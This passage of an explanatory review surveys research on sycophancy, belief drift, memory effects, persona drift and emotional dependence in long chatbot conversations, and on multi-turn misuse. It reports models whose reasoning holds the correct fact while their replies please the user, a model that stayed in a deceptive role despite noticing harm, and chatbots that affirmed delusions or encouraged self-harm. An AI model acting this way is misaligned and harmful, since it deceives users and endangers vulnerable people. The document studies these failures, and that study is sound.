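Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues checked whether the correct position still appeared in that reasoning when a model collapsed. On the false assumptions, it did in 76 of DeepSeek's 92 collapses, 79 of the 95 they could check for Gemini, and 26 of 52 for Claude. Terra's reasoning isn't visible. In the traffic-light case, DeepSeek's written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note didn't appear in the reply.

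In most of these collapses, then, the model seems neither to have forgotten the fact nor to have been persuaded by the user. Tang and colleagues go further and conclude that the model chooses to please the user, but the reasoning traces support that less firmly. A trace doesn't fully show how a model arrives at its reply, and a correct fact can appear in it because the model is restating what the argument is about. Still, a company that can read the traces could use them to catch many of these failures, since the correct fact is already there.

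### A rate that cannot fall

Conversations that have collapsed stay in the count, so Terra's total can only rise or stay level. Its rise from 25% to 65% therefore doesn't by itself show that resistance wore away, since a model with the same small chance of giving in to every objection would also produce a rising line.

To see whether later objections work better than earlier ones, we need the rate among conversations that are still holding. If $C_t$ is the percentage that have collapsed by exchange $t$, the share of surviving conversations that collapse between exchanges $a$ and $b$ is

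$$\frac{C_b - C_a}{100 - C_a}.$$

After five exchanges, Terra was still giving the correct answer in 75 conversations, and it gave that answer up in 20 of them (about 27%) over the next five exchanges. In the three later blocks of five, it did so in 8 of 55 conversations (15%), 5 of 47 (11%) and 7 of 42 (17%). The table below shows the same calculation for the other models. The first column excludes conversations in which the model was wrong from the start, and it covers four objections, while each of the other columns covers five.

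| Model | Exchanges 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

Terra's rate falls by about half after the tenth exchange. The small rise at the end is a difference of two conversations, so it could easily be chance. Terra's overall figures therefore don't suggest that the model becomes easier to break as the argument goes on.

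They don't show that the model becomes firmer either, because the easiest cases collapse first. If half the questions have a 45% chance of collapse in every block of five exchanges and the other half have a 5% chance, a quarter of all conversations collapse in the first block, then 20% of the remaining conversations in the second and 15% in the third. The rate falls even though no conversation has become safer, because a growing share of the remaining conversations involve questions on which the model was hard to move from the start.

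This sorting can only lower the rate, so a rise is more informative. Gemini's rate rose from 48% to 86%. The second block had one more objection than the first, but five objections as effective as the first four would have raised it only to about 56%. Similarly, none of Terra's conversations about the stereotypes collapsed in the first five exchanges, but ten did in the next five. The pressure seems to have built up in these cases, though the later objections may have been better, since the simulated user had to find a new one each time.

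The quality of the objections matters. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive simulated user with prewritten scripts, the share of conversations in which DeepSeek collapsed by the fifth exchange fell from 50% to 20%. When they kept the adaptive user but restricted it to four tactics, the share was 33%. All these conversations had the same number of exchanges, so length can't account for the difference.

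The judge's score dropped after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of appeals to (faulty) logic and 21.6% of plain disagreements, so faulty arguments worked no better than simply disagreeing. The most effective tactic was pity, in which the user says that the correction makes them feel stupid or dismissed. On the false assumptions, the score fell after 80% of those messages. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to pity when the model's answers were already shifting, but the gap is large enough that timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

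### Length without an argument

In those conversations, each additional exchange also added an objection. To separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure, researchers need to test long contexts that contain no pressure.

The Meta study did this with 14 models and 3,298 test messages. Each message came from an invented person and contained a claim. The researchers put different material before it, such as a one-paragraph profile of that person or 32,000 tokens of conversation, and had the model write a single reply. The conversation was the same for every model, and the tested model had written none of it. The table shows how each kind of material changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with sending the message alone.

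| Material before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +6.97 |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens containing personal conversation | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The profile, then the maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| The profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 |

All 14 models became more agreeable when given the user's own profile, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to having a profile. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it was someone else's.

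Sycophancy fell slightly after the analytical conversation, which is good evidence that length alone doesn't raise it. But this result may understate the effect of a long neutral chat, because pages of exact answers to maths questions could make a model stricter.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used a different kind of filler and got a different result. They joined unrelated conversations about facts and writing, then asked for advice on personal disputes in which members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The filler raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 15 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figure is less reliable because the researchers had to discard 55% of these contexts after the model produced gibberish. The Gemini result is stronger evidence, and it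 suggests that some models become more agreeable after a long conversation about unrelated topics.

Current evidence suggests that pressure from the user accounts for most of the change in a model's answers. Personal content has a smaller effect that varies by model, and length alone has little or no effect on average. The effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, because one study counts collapses after up to 24 objections and the other grades a single reply. Length still matters indirectly in everyday use, because longer conversations leave more room for objections and personal details.

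Personal content can also make pressure more effective. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a debating position against another copy for ten rounds. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent didn't make it switch sides significantly more often. When the opponent based its objections on invented personal experience, the odds of a switch were about 2.4 times as high as with generic objections. Switching isn't always a mistake, since the other side may have the better case. But the researchers found the same pattern when the model was defending a user's long-term goal, such as exercising without injury, against what the user wanted at that moment.

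Personal details don't always make a model more compliant, however. Across nine models, Kelley and Riedl compared replies written with and without a user profile. For open-ended advice, the replies with a profile were usually warmer, but they accepted more of the user's framing of the problem in only 27% of pairs. A model can also use personal details to question how a user sees their situation. In judgments about who was to blame for a quarrel, profiles made the tone more validating but didn't change whom the models blamed. Users might well mistake that warmth for agreement.

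### Changing a model's opinions by talking and reading

Many questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can only check whether a model's answers to these stay the same. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, borderline safety requests and political issues, gave them a task, and then asked again. They use "belief" to mean what a model states or which action it picks.

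GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after debating another model for ten rounds, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% and 27.2%, respectively. These changes weren't necessarily for the worse, since some of GPT-5's may have been towards caution. Claude often refused the safety requests, which made it more likely to persuade its partner that a request was harmful.

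The models' stated positions changed within the first few rounds and then levelled off, but the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation went on. A company that tests only what a model says after a short exchange could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

In the reading experiments, the models read works by political and historical figures, without anyone arguing with them, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally towards the politics of what they had read. With conservative works, the shift grew as the researchers increased the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive works, the shift mostly appeared early or not at all, because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move that way.

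Length did matter for the conservative works, but unlike 32,000 tokens of maths, they had a consistent outlook. Geng and colleagues also tried removing the passages most relevant to the questions. On a selected set of topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative works, and still changed between 83% and 90% when the researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic. The models seem to have absorbed the general outlook of a text as well as its specific arguments, though the method for finding relevant sentences was crude and may have missed some.

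### What memory leaves out

Products with memory usually store notes that are much shorter than the original chats. A few of these notes often influence the model more than the whole conversation does.

Jain and colleagues used real conversations to compare how chat histories and user profiles affect sycophancy. Over two weeks, 38 students each asked a chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal disputes, supplying either a student's full history or a profile distilled from it. With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic advice 30% of the time. The history raised that rate by an estimated 12 percentage points and the profile by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1, and only the history had one on Llama 4 Scout. The profiles came with an instruction to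 personalise the answer, which may explain part of their effect.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied what gets lost when software turns a conversation into notes. They generated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief and the assistant responds. The model then answered a multiple-choice question on the subject, with either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. They counted how often the model answered correctly without any context but chose the answer that matched the user's mistake when given the conversation or the notes.

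On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation. With notes from a memory system, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0, whose notes averaged only 47 tokens. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The likely reason is that these systems mainly record what the user said and discard the assistant's correction. Mem0's rate was nearly the same whether the assistant supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It dropped to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism, because the retraction also came from the user. In the Lisbon example, an objection from the model would probably not change the note about trouble with stairs, but the user's own "No, that's my father" might.

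Better notes would fix much of this. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts. Memory can also improve answers, since Mem0's notes turned about 87% of the model's wrong moral answers into right ones when the user's stored belief was correct. A memory system moves the model towards the user's beliefs, so its value depends on how often those beliefs are right.

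*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. It gave 18 models stored notes about a user and questions that called for an objective answer. The median model let the user's stored beliefs distort its answer in 97% of cases. In a separate set of cases, it brought in irrelevant notes from another part of the user's life 53% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59% and 4%. But the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. The figures therefore show that almost every model has this weakness, and don't measure how often users encounter it.

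Withholding notes prevents some distorted answers but also deprives the model of helpful information. Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only the notes closely related to the question. At the strictest setting, distorted answers fell from 88% to 14%, but the model failed to make full use of a helpful note 97% of the time, up from 20%. A vegetarian, for example, would have to mention their diet again in every chat.

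### When the assistant slips out of character

The models given political books seemed to pick up an outlook from the text. The assistant's character may change in a similar way when a conversation takes on a particular tone. Lu and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for this change inside three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. As the model answered, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these to get a typical pattern for each character, then subtracted the average pattern across all characters from the pattern for the model's ordinary self. The resulting direction is called the assistant axis, and a reply's position along it shows how closely the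 model resembles its usual assistant self at that point. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards lie near the other.

The researchers next had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 rounds. The three models being tested stayed close to the assistant's end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as with a therapist, or questioned the model about its own nature. This happened with every model that played the user.

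Where a reply falls on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, even though the change looks gradual on a graph. That message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. A request for a checklist kept the model in character at any stage, while a demand to stop hedging about its feelings moved it out of character. The earlier conversation still matters because few people would make such a demand without building up to it.

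A model can leave the assistant's character without becoming harmful. A model playing a demon answered more dangerous questions than one playing an angel, even though both were about equally far from the assistant. But across all the roles, distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and replies close to the assistant's character were very rarely harmful. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

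Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the model in place with a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the model's activations at one layer, $v$ is the assistant axis and $\tau$ is a minimum position along it, they replace $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position. If it is above the minimum, the subtracted term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to the minimum and changes nothing else about the activations. The researchers set the minimum near the position of a typical assistant reply and applied it at several layers at once.

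This method cut harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% on prompts designed to draw them into a dangerous role, without lowering their scores on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. It also prevented the worst replies in the distressed user's conversation. Using it requires changing a model's internal computation, which ordinary users and most companies that build on another developer's model can't do. It wouldn't necessarily stop sycophancy, since a model can give in about traffic lights while sounding exactly like a helpful assistant.

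## Emotional dependence and reinforced delusions

The distressed user Llama encouraged in that experiment was simulated, but many real people take their troubles to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health.

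Companionship means using a chatbot for company. Emotional reliance means using one to cope with feelings. Harmful dependence begins when someone struggles to do without the chatbot and the habit damages something they need, such as sleep or friendships.

Suppose Clara, who is lonely after moving to Lisbon for work, talks to a chatbot every evening and feels better afterwards. Three months later she sees friends once a week instead of three times. This is companionship, and if she opens the app whenever she feels low, it is also emotional reliance. We can't yet tell whether it is harmful dependence, because two of her friends may have moved away and the chatbot may be filling evenings that would otherwise be empty. Dependence is more likely if she turns down invitations to keep her evening chat and panics when the service is down. A researcher would record an improvement if they measured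 only her loneliness, but a decline if they measured only her time with friends.

### Relief from loneliness

Clara's relief is probably real. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking with a task-focused assistant. It helped about as much as talking with a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. The relief was temporary, though it also appeared in a week-long experiment.

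The same paper describes another study in which some people texted a companion chatbot every day while others texted a randomly chosen peer. Loneliness fell more among those who texted a peer. The study design favoured the human peers, because the pairs had first met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

Longer studies have found benefits too. Over six weeks, students given a wellness-oriented companion app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who didn't get it. Moore and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. These results show that a chatbot built to help can be better than nothing, but they are weaker evidence about people who choose to talk to a general-purpose chatbot for hours a day.

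### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a larger trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with ChatGPT. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

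The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper reported several differences, for example that personal conversations left people lonelier but less dependent, and these now deserve little weight. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the null result doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Participants were on average less lonely at the end, but for the same reason, the researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the season or the holidays.

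People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all the outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is the trial's best-known finding, but nobody assigned the amount of use, so it is a correlation. The researchers did account for how people started out. In simplified form, they fitted

$$L_{\text{end}} = a + b\,L_{\text{start}} + c\,M + e,$$

where $L$ is loneliness, $M$ is daily minutes of use and $e$ is everything else that affects loneliness. The estimate of $c$ compares people who started out equally lonely but used the chatbot for different amounts of time.

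That comparison can't show whether the chatting or the loneliness came first. If a participant's relationship ends in the second week, she may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Her starting score was measured before the break-up, so some of the loneliness from the break-up is counted in $c$ as an effect of the minutes she spent chatting. A positive $c$ could mean that chatting made people lonelier, that loneliness made them chat more, or that something else caused both.

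### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, but it was an observational study. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

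We would expect this pattern if chatbots displace friends, but the link is small. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in well-being.

The order of events is also less clear than the year-long gap suggests, because the measures of chatbot use, time with people and well-being in this chain all come from the second survey. Someone might have lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to the chatbot. The earlier measure of intensity had no significant direct association with later well-being (β = −0.03, p = .51) and was linked to it only through later use.

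So the objection that vulnerable people choose heavy use still stands. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who had used companion chatbots before ended up more emotionally dependent than others with the same starting scores. This fits the objection, although earlier use might itself have made them vulnerable, and both processes may be happening. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) concludes from earlier research that companions can help isolated people, but that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially for people with little human support. To separate the two, researchers could ask a random half of willing heavy users to cut down for a few months and see whether they become less lonely.

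### Causing a delusion and reinforcing one

Moore and colleagues use the psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. A chatbot causes a delusion if the person would not have developed it otherwise. A chatbot can also do serious harm by reinforcing a delusion, which means taking a belief that already existed or was forming and making it firmer, more elaborate or more likely to lead to action.

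The difference is hard to establish in any one case, because psychosis often begins without a chatbot. People also build delusions out of whatever technology is around them. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires.

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families reported it. Many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority label from human raters 77.9% of the time on a test sample.

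The study found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. A chatbot told one user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. These percentages describe 19 people with bad outcomes, and the most active of them contributed far more messages than the rest. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how often the same chatbots attributed grand significance to the ideas of contented users.

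In one case, someone started using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This looks more like the chatbot causing a delusion than reinforcing one, because the chat log starts before the belief does. But the researchers had no diagnoses or medical histories, and an illness could have begun during those months even without the chatbot.

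Some participants also worked to keep the delusion going across chats. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into many new conversations and kept revising it. Starting a new chat can remove the context that led a model to respond badly, but these users manually carried that context over.

### How common these conversations are

Records of ordinary use give a better idea of scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or take over personal decisions. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the person.

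| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | about 1 in 6,000 |
| Severe attachment to Claude | about 1 in 1,200 |
| Severe reliance or dependency | about 1 in 2,500 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | about 1 in 2,100 |

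Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, as when Claude confirms that a user's partner is a narcissist. The first row is therefore not a rate of delusions, though severe cases did include persecution stories and claims to be a prophet, which Claude affirmed with words such as "CONFIRMED".

Small classification errors matter a great deal when something is this rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the cases in the first row would be mistakes. In validation, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which does not rule out errors of that size. The classifier also misses people who come to harm and never mention it to Claude.

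In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so each of the first two groups would include roughly 1.2 million people and the third roughly 560,000. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

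These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not how many are in distress because of it, since some people in any population this large will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week. The quality of ChatGPT's replies to these people is important even if it caused none of their crises.

### A feedback loop, link by link

Clinicians and researchers have proposed that conversation can deepen a false belief through a feedback loop, according to the clinical literature review in *DelusionEval* (2026). In the proposed loop, the user discloses something personal, the chatbot validates it, the user returns with a larger claim, and the conversation lengthens, which leads to more disclosure. The evidence for these links varies.

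**From disclosure to validation.** Experiments on models support this link. In the Meta study from the previous section, all 14 models inappropriately agreed with the user more often when they had the user's own profile. The 19 logs show a similar pattern in real conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within its next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual level. In the logs, though, the conversation may already have been romantic, which could explain both the user's message and the chatbot's.

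**From validation to conviction.** In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether validation from a chatbot makes people more convinced that they are right, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those with the endorsing chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger there, and they did not change significantly when the reply had a warm tone or when participants were told that it came from a person.

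This is strong evidence that validation affects judgment, but it doesn't isolate the harm of sycophancy. The comparison chatbot disapproved of people's behaviour, and the study had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, the researchers also didn't know who had been in the wrong, so some participants who left more confident may have been right. Quarrels are also very different from delusions, and researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on delusions by assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that agrees they are being followed.

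A little arithmetic shows how repeated agreement could still move a sensible person a long way. Suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance of being true and thinks the chatbot agrees with 80% of true ideas and 30% of false ones. If the user treats each reply as fresh evidence, the odds after $n$ agreements are

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{n}.$$

After five agreements, the user would put the chance at about 58%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and the chance is still 1%. The user's only mistakes are assuming that the chatbot agrees selectively and that each reply is independent.

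The evidence that conviction leads to escalation comes from case records. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and in most of the groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users sought confirmation, got it and built on it. Conversations in which users kept asking Claude for moral verdicts or scripts for personal messages mostly stayed at the same level, so asking for approval doesn't always lead to escalation. Escalation might be specific to beliefs that allow any new event to be taken as proof. It could also have a cause other than the chatbot, since someone whose psychosis is worsening would make larger claims over time whatever the chatbot wrote.

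**From validation and escalation to longer use.** Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the endorsing chatbot than to the critical one. This experiment supports an effect on people's wish to return, which is much weaker than the "dependence" in the paper's title. In the 19 logs, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and a user in love with a chatbot would have reason to keep writing whatever the chatbot said.

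The year-long survey is evidence against part of the loop. People who disclosed more to chatbots at the start did not use them more intensively a year later (β = −0.03, p = .57), but intensive users later disclosed more (β = 0.28). Confiding in a chatbot may be more a result of heavy use than a cause of it, at least over a year.

Developers may keep the loop going by training on users' approval. In feedback data from Claude, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Anthropic reports that ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation favourably, so their ratings would not alert a company training on them to the problem.

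### Adam Raine and the limits of safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In its answer to the complaint in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use, including by getting around safeguards.

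These are claims by two opposing parties, not a court's findings, and parts of both could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer in another message, so we learn little about its worst reply by counting the good ones.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI described a failure of this kind in *Helping people when they need it most*. It acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This describes the product in general and doesn't establish what happened in the Raine case.

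It also leaves open which feature of a long conversation causes the harm. Length alone had little effect on average in the tests of sycophancy, but a long conversation about despair also contains personal history, repeated pressure and a consistently bleak tone. If the tone is the problem, limiting the number of messages would help less than recognising the kind of conversation taking place.

In the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. It acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2%, which is not in itself a failure, since therapists do the same. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged it, 17%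 and a third. These percentages come from too few messages and too few people to be safe estimates for other users, but each harmful reply is still a failure.

OpenAI has since changed its models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI later added safety summaries, meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time. Meanwhile, the lawsuits have multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five complaints from private plaintiffs and eight from state attorneys general in a single week of October 2026. One of that month's suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

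## Misuse carried out over several messages

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to injure, defraud or otherwise wrong other people. In the delusion logs, by contrast, the person at greatest risk was usually the user.

Suppose a fraudster wants to collect deposits on a Lisbon flat that doesn't exist. He could find sample adverts and a guide to local rents through a web search, but he could get more from a conversation with a language model.

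- **Explanations fitted to his skill.** If he doesn't understand a term in a Portuguese lease, he can keep asking until he does.
- **Help when a step fails.** When a would-be tenant stops replying, he can paste in their messages and ask what put her off.
- **Parts of a task whose purpose no single message shows.** He can ask for a description of a two-bedroom flat, a translation, a receipt and a polite reminder about a deposit. Honest landlords need all of these too.

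The same history can also give him away. If he mentions early on that there is no flat, the provider has good reason to treat the deposit reminder as part of a fraud. The request for a reminder alone would have contained no evidence of fraud. But models can refuse less reliably over several turns than in answer to a single request.

### What the threat reports describe

AI companies publish accounts of misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. When a test firing apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

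Neither a web search nor an answer written before the test could have dealt with that failure. The group's full intent was not clear from any single session. But the group already had hardware and expertise, and Anthropic blocked many of its requests. The company has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic calls each request "individually mundane". A patient person could have found much of the information with a search engine, so Claude mainly saved clerical work. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and a single briefing like this is better evidence of the purpose than many price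 enquiries.

Sometimes the long conversation is with the victim. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people, but advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio made money by keeping people talking, so a single answer would have been of little use to it.

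The studio's hidden instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Similarly, in the traffic-light argument, DeepSeek had the right answer in its reasoning but didn't give it in its reply.

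Much of the model's help in such cases is office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to write to victims and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. They also used it to produce daily reports estimating how much money they could take from each victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes a Cambodian crime network trying to make its existing work more efficient.

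We can't tell from these accounts how much harm the models added. The companies chose their most notable cases, and nobody knows how well the same groups would have managed without a model. OpenAI's evidence on the romance scam's income comes mainly from what the scammers typed, and the company couldn't verify it.

### The same question from two people

A refused request can help investigators even when the refusal doesn't stop the user. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI could tell from the two requests that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and its investigators used details from the report to find matching posts online. Few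 people had seen the posts, and the campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views.

That user spelled out the plan, but most conversations are less clear. Suppose Dora and Emil each ask a chatbot how much of a common heart medicine is dangerous for an adult. Dora has spent twenty minutes asking how the medicine works and what nurses should watch for. Emil has spent the same time complaining about his brother-in-law, and two messages ago he wrote that he wanted to hurt the man.

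A fair system should ask how much more often each history comes from people who intend harm than from people who don't. If $h$ is the history, then

$$\text{odds of harmful intent after } h = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(h \mid \text{harm})}{P(h \mid \text{no harm})}.$$

Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask this question intends harm, and a remark like Emil's is 1,000 times as common among them as among everyone else. The chance that Emil intends harm is then about 1%. Dora's questions change the estimate little, because someone with bad intentions could ask them too. If they are half as common among people who intend harm as among everyone else, the chance that she intends harm falls from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000.

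Although a 1% chance is far too low to call Emil a poisoner, the reply should leave out the dangerous amount, because a mistake could kill someone and, if Emil is innocent, he can still ask a pharmacist. The reply should also respond to what he wrote about his brother-in-law and explain how to get urgent help if anyone has already taken too much. Dora should get an ordinary textbook answer.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar approach. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to use earlier messages to interpret an ambiguous request, and to withhold harmful details or calm the situation where necessary.

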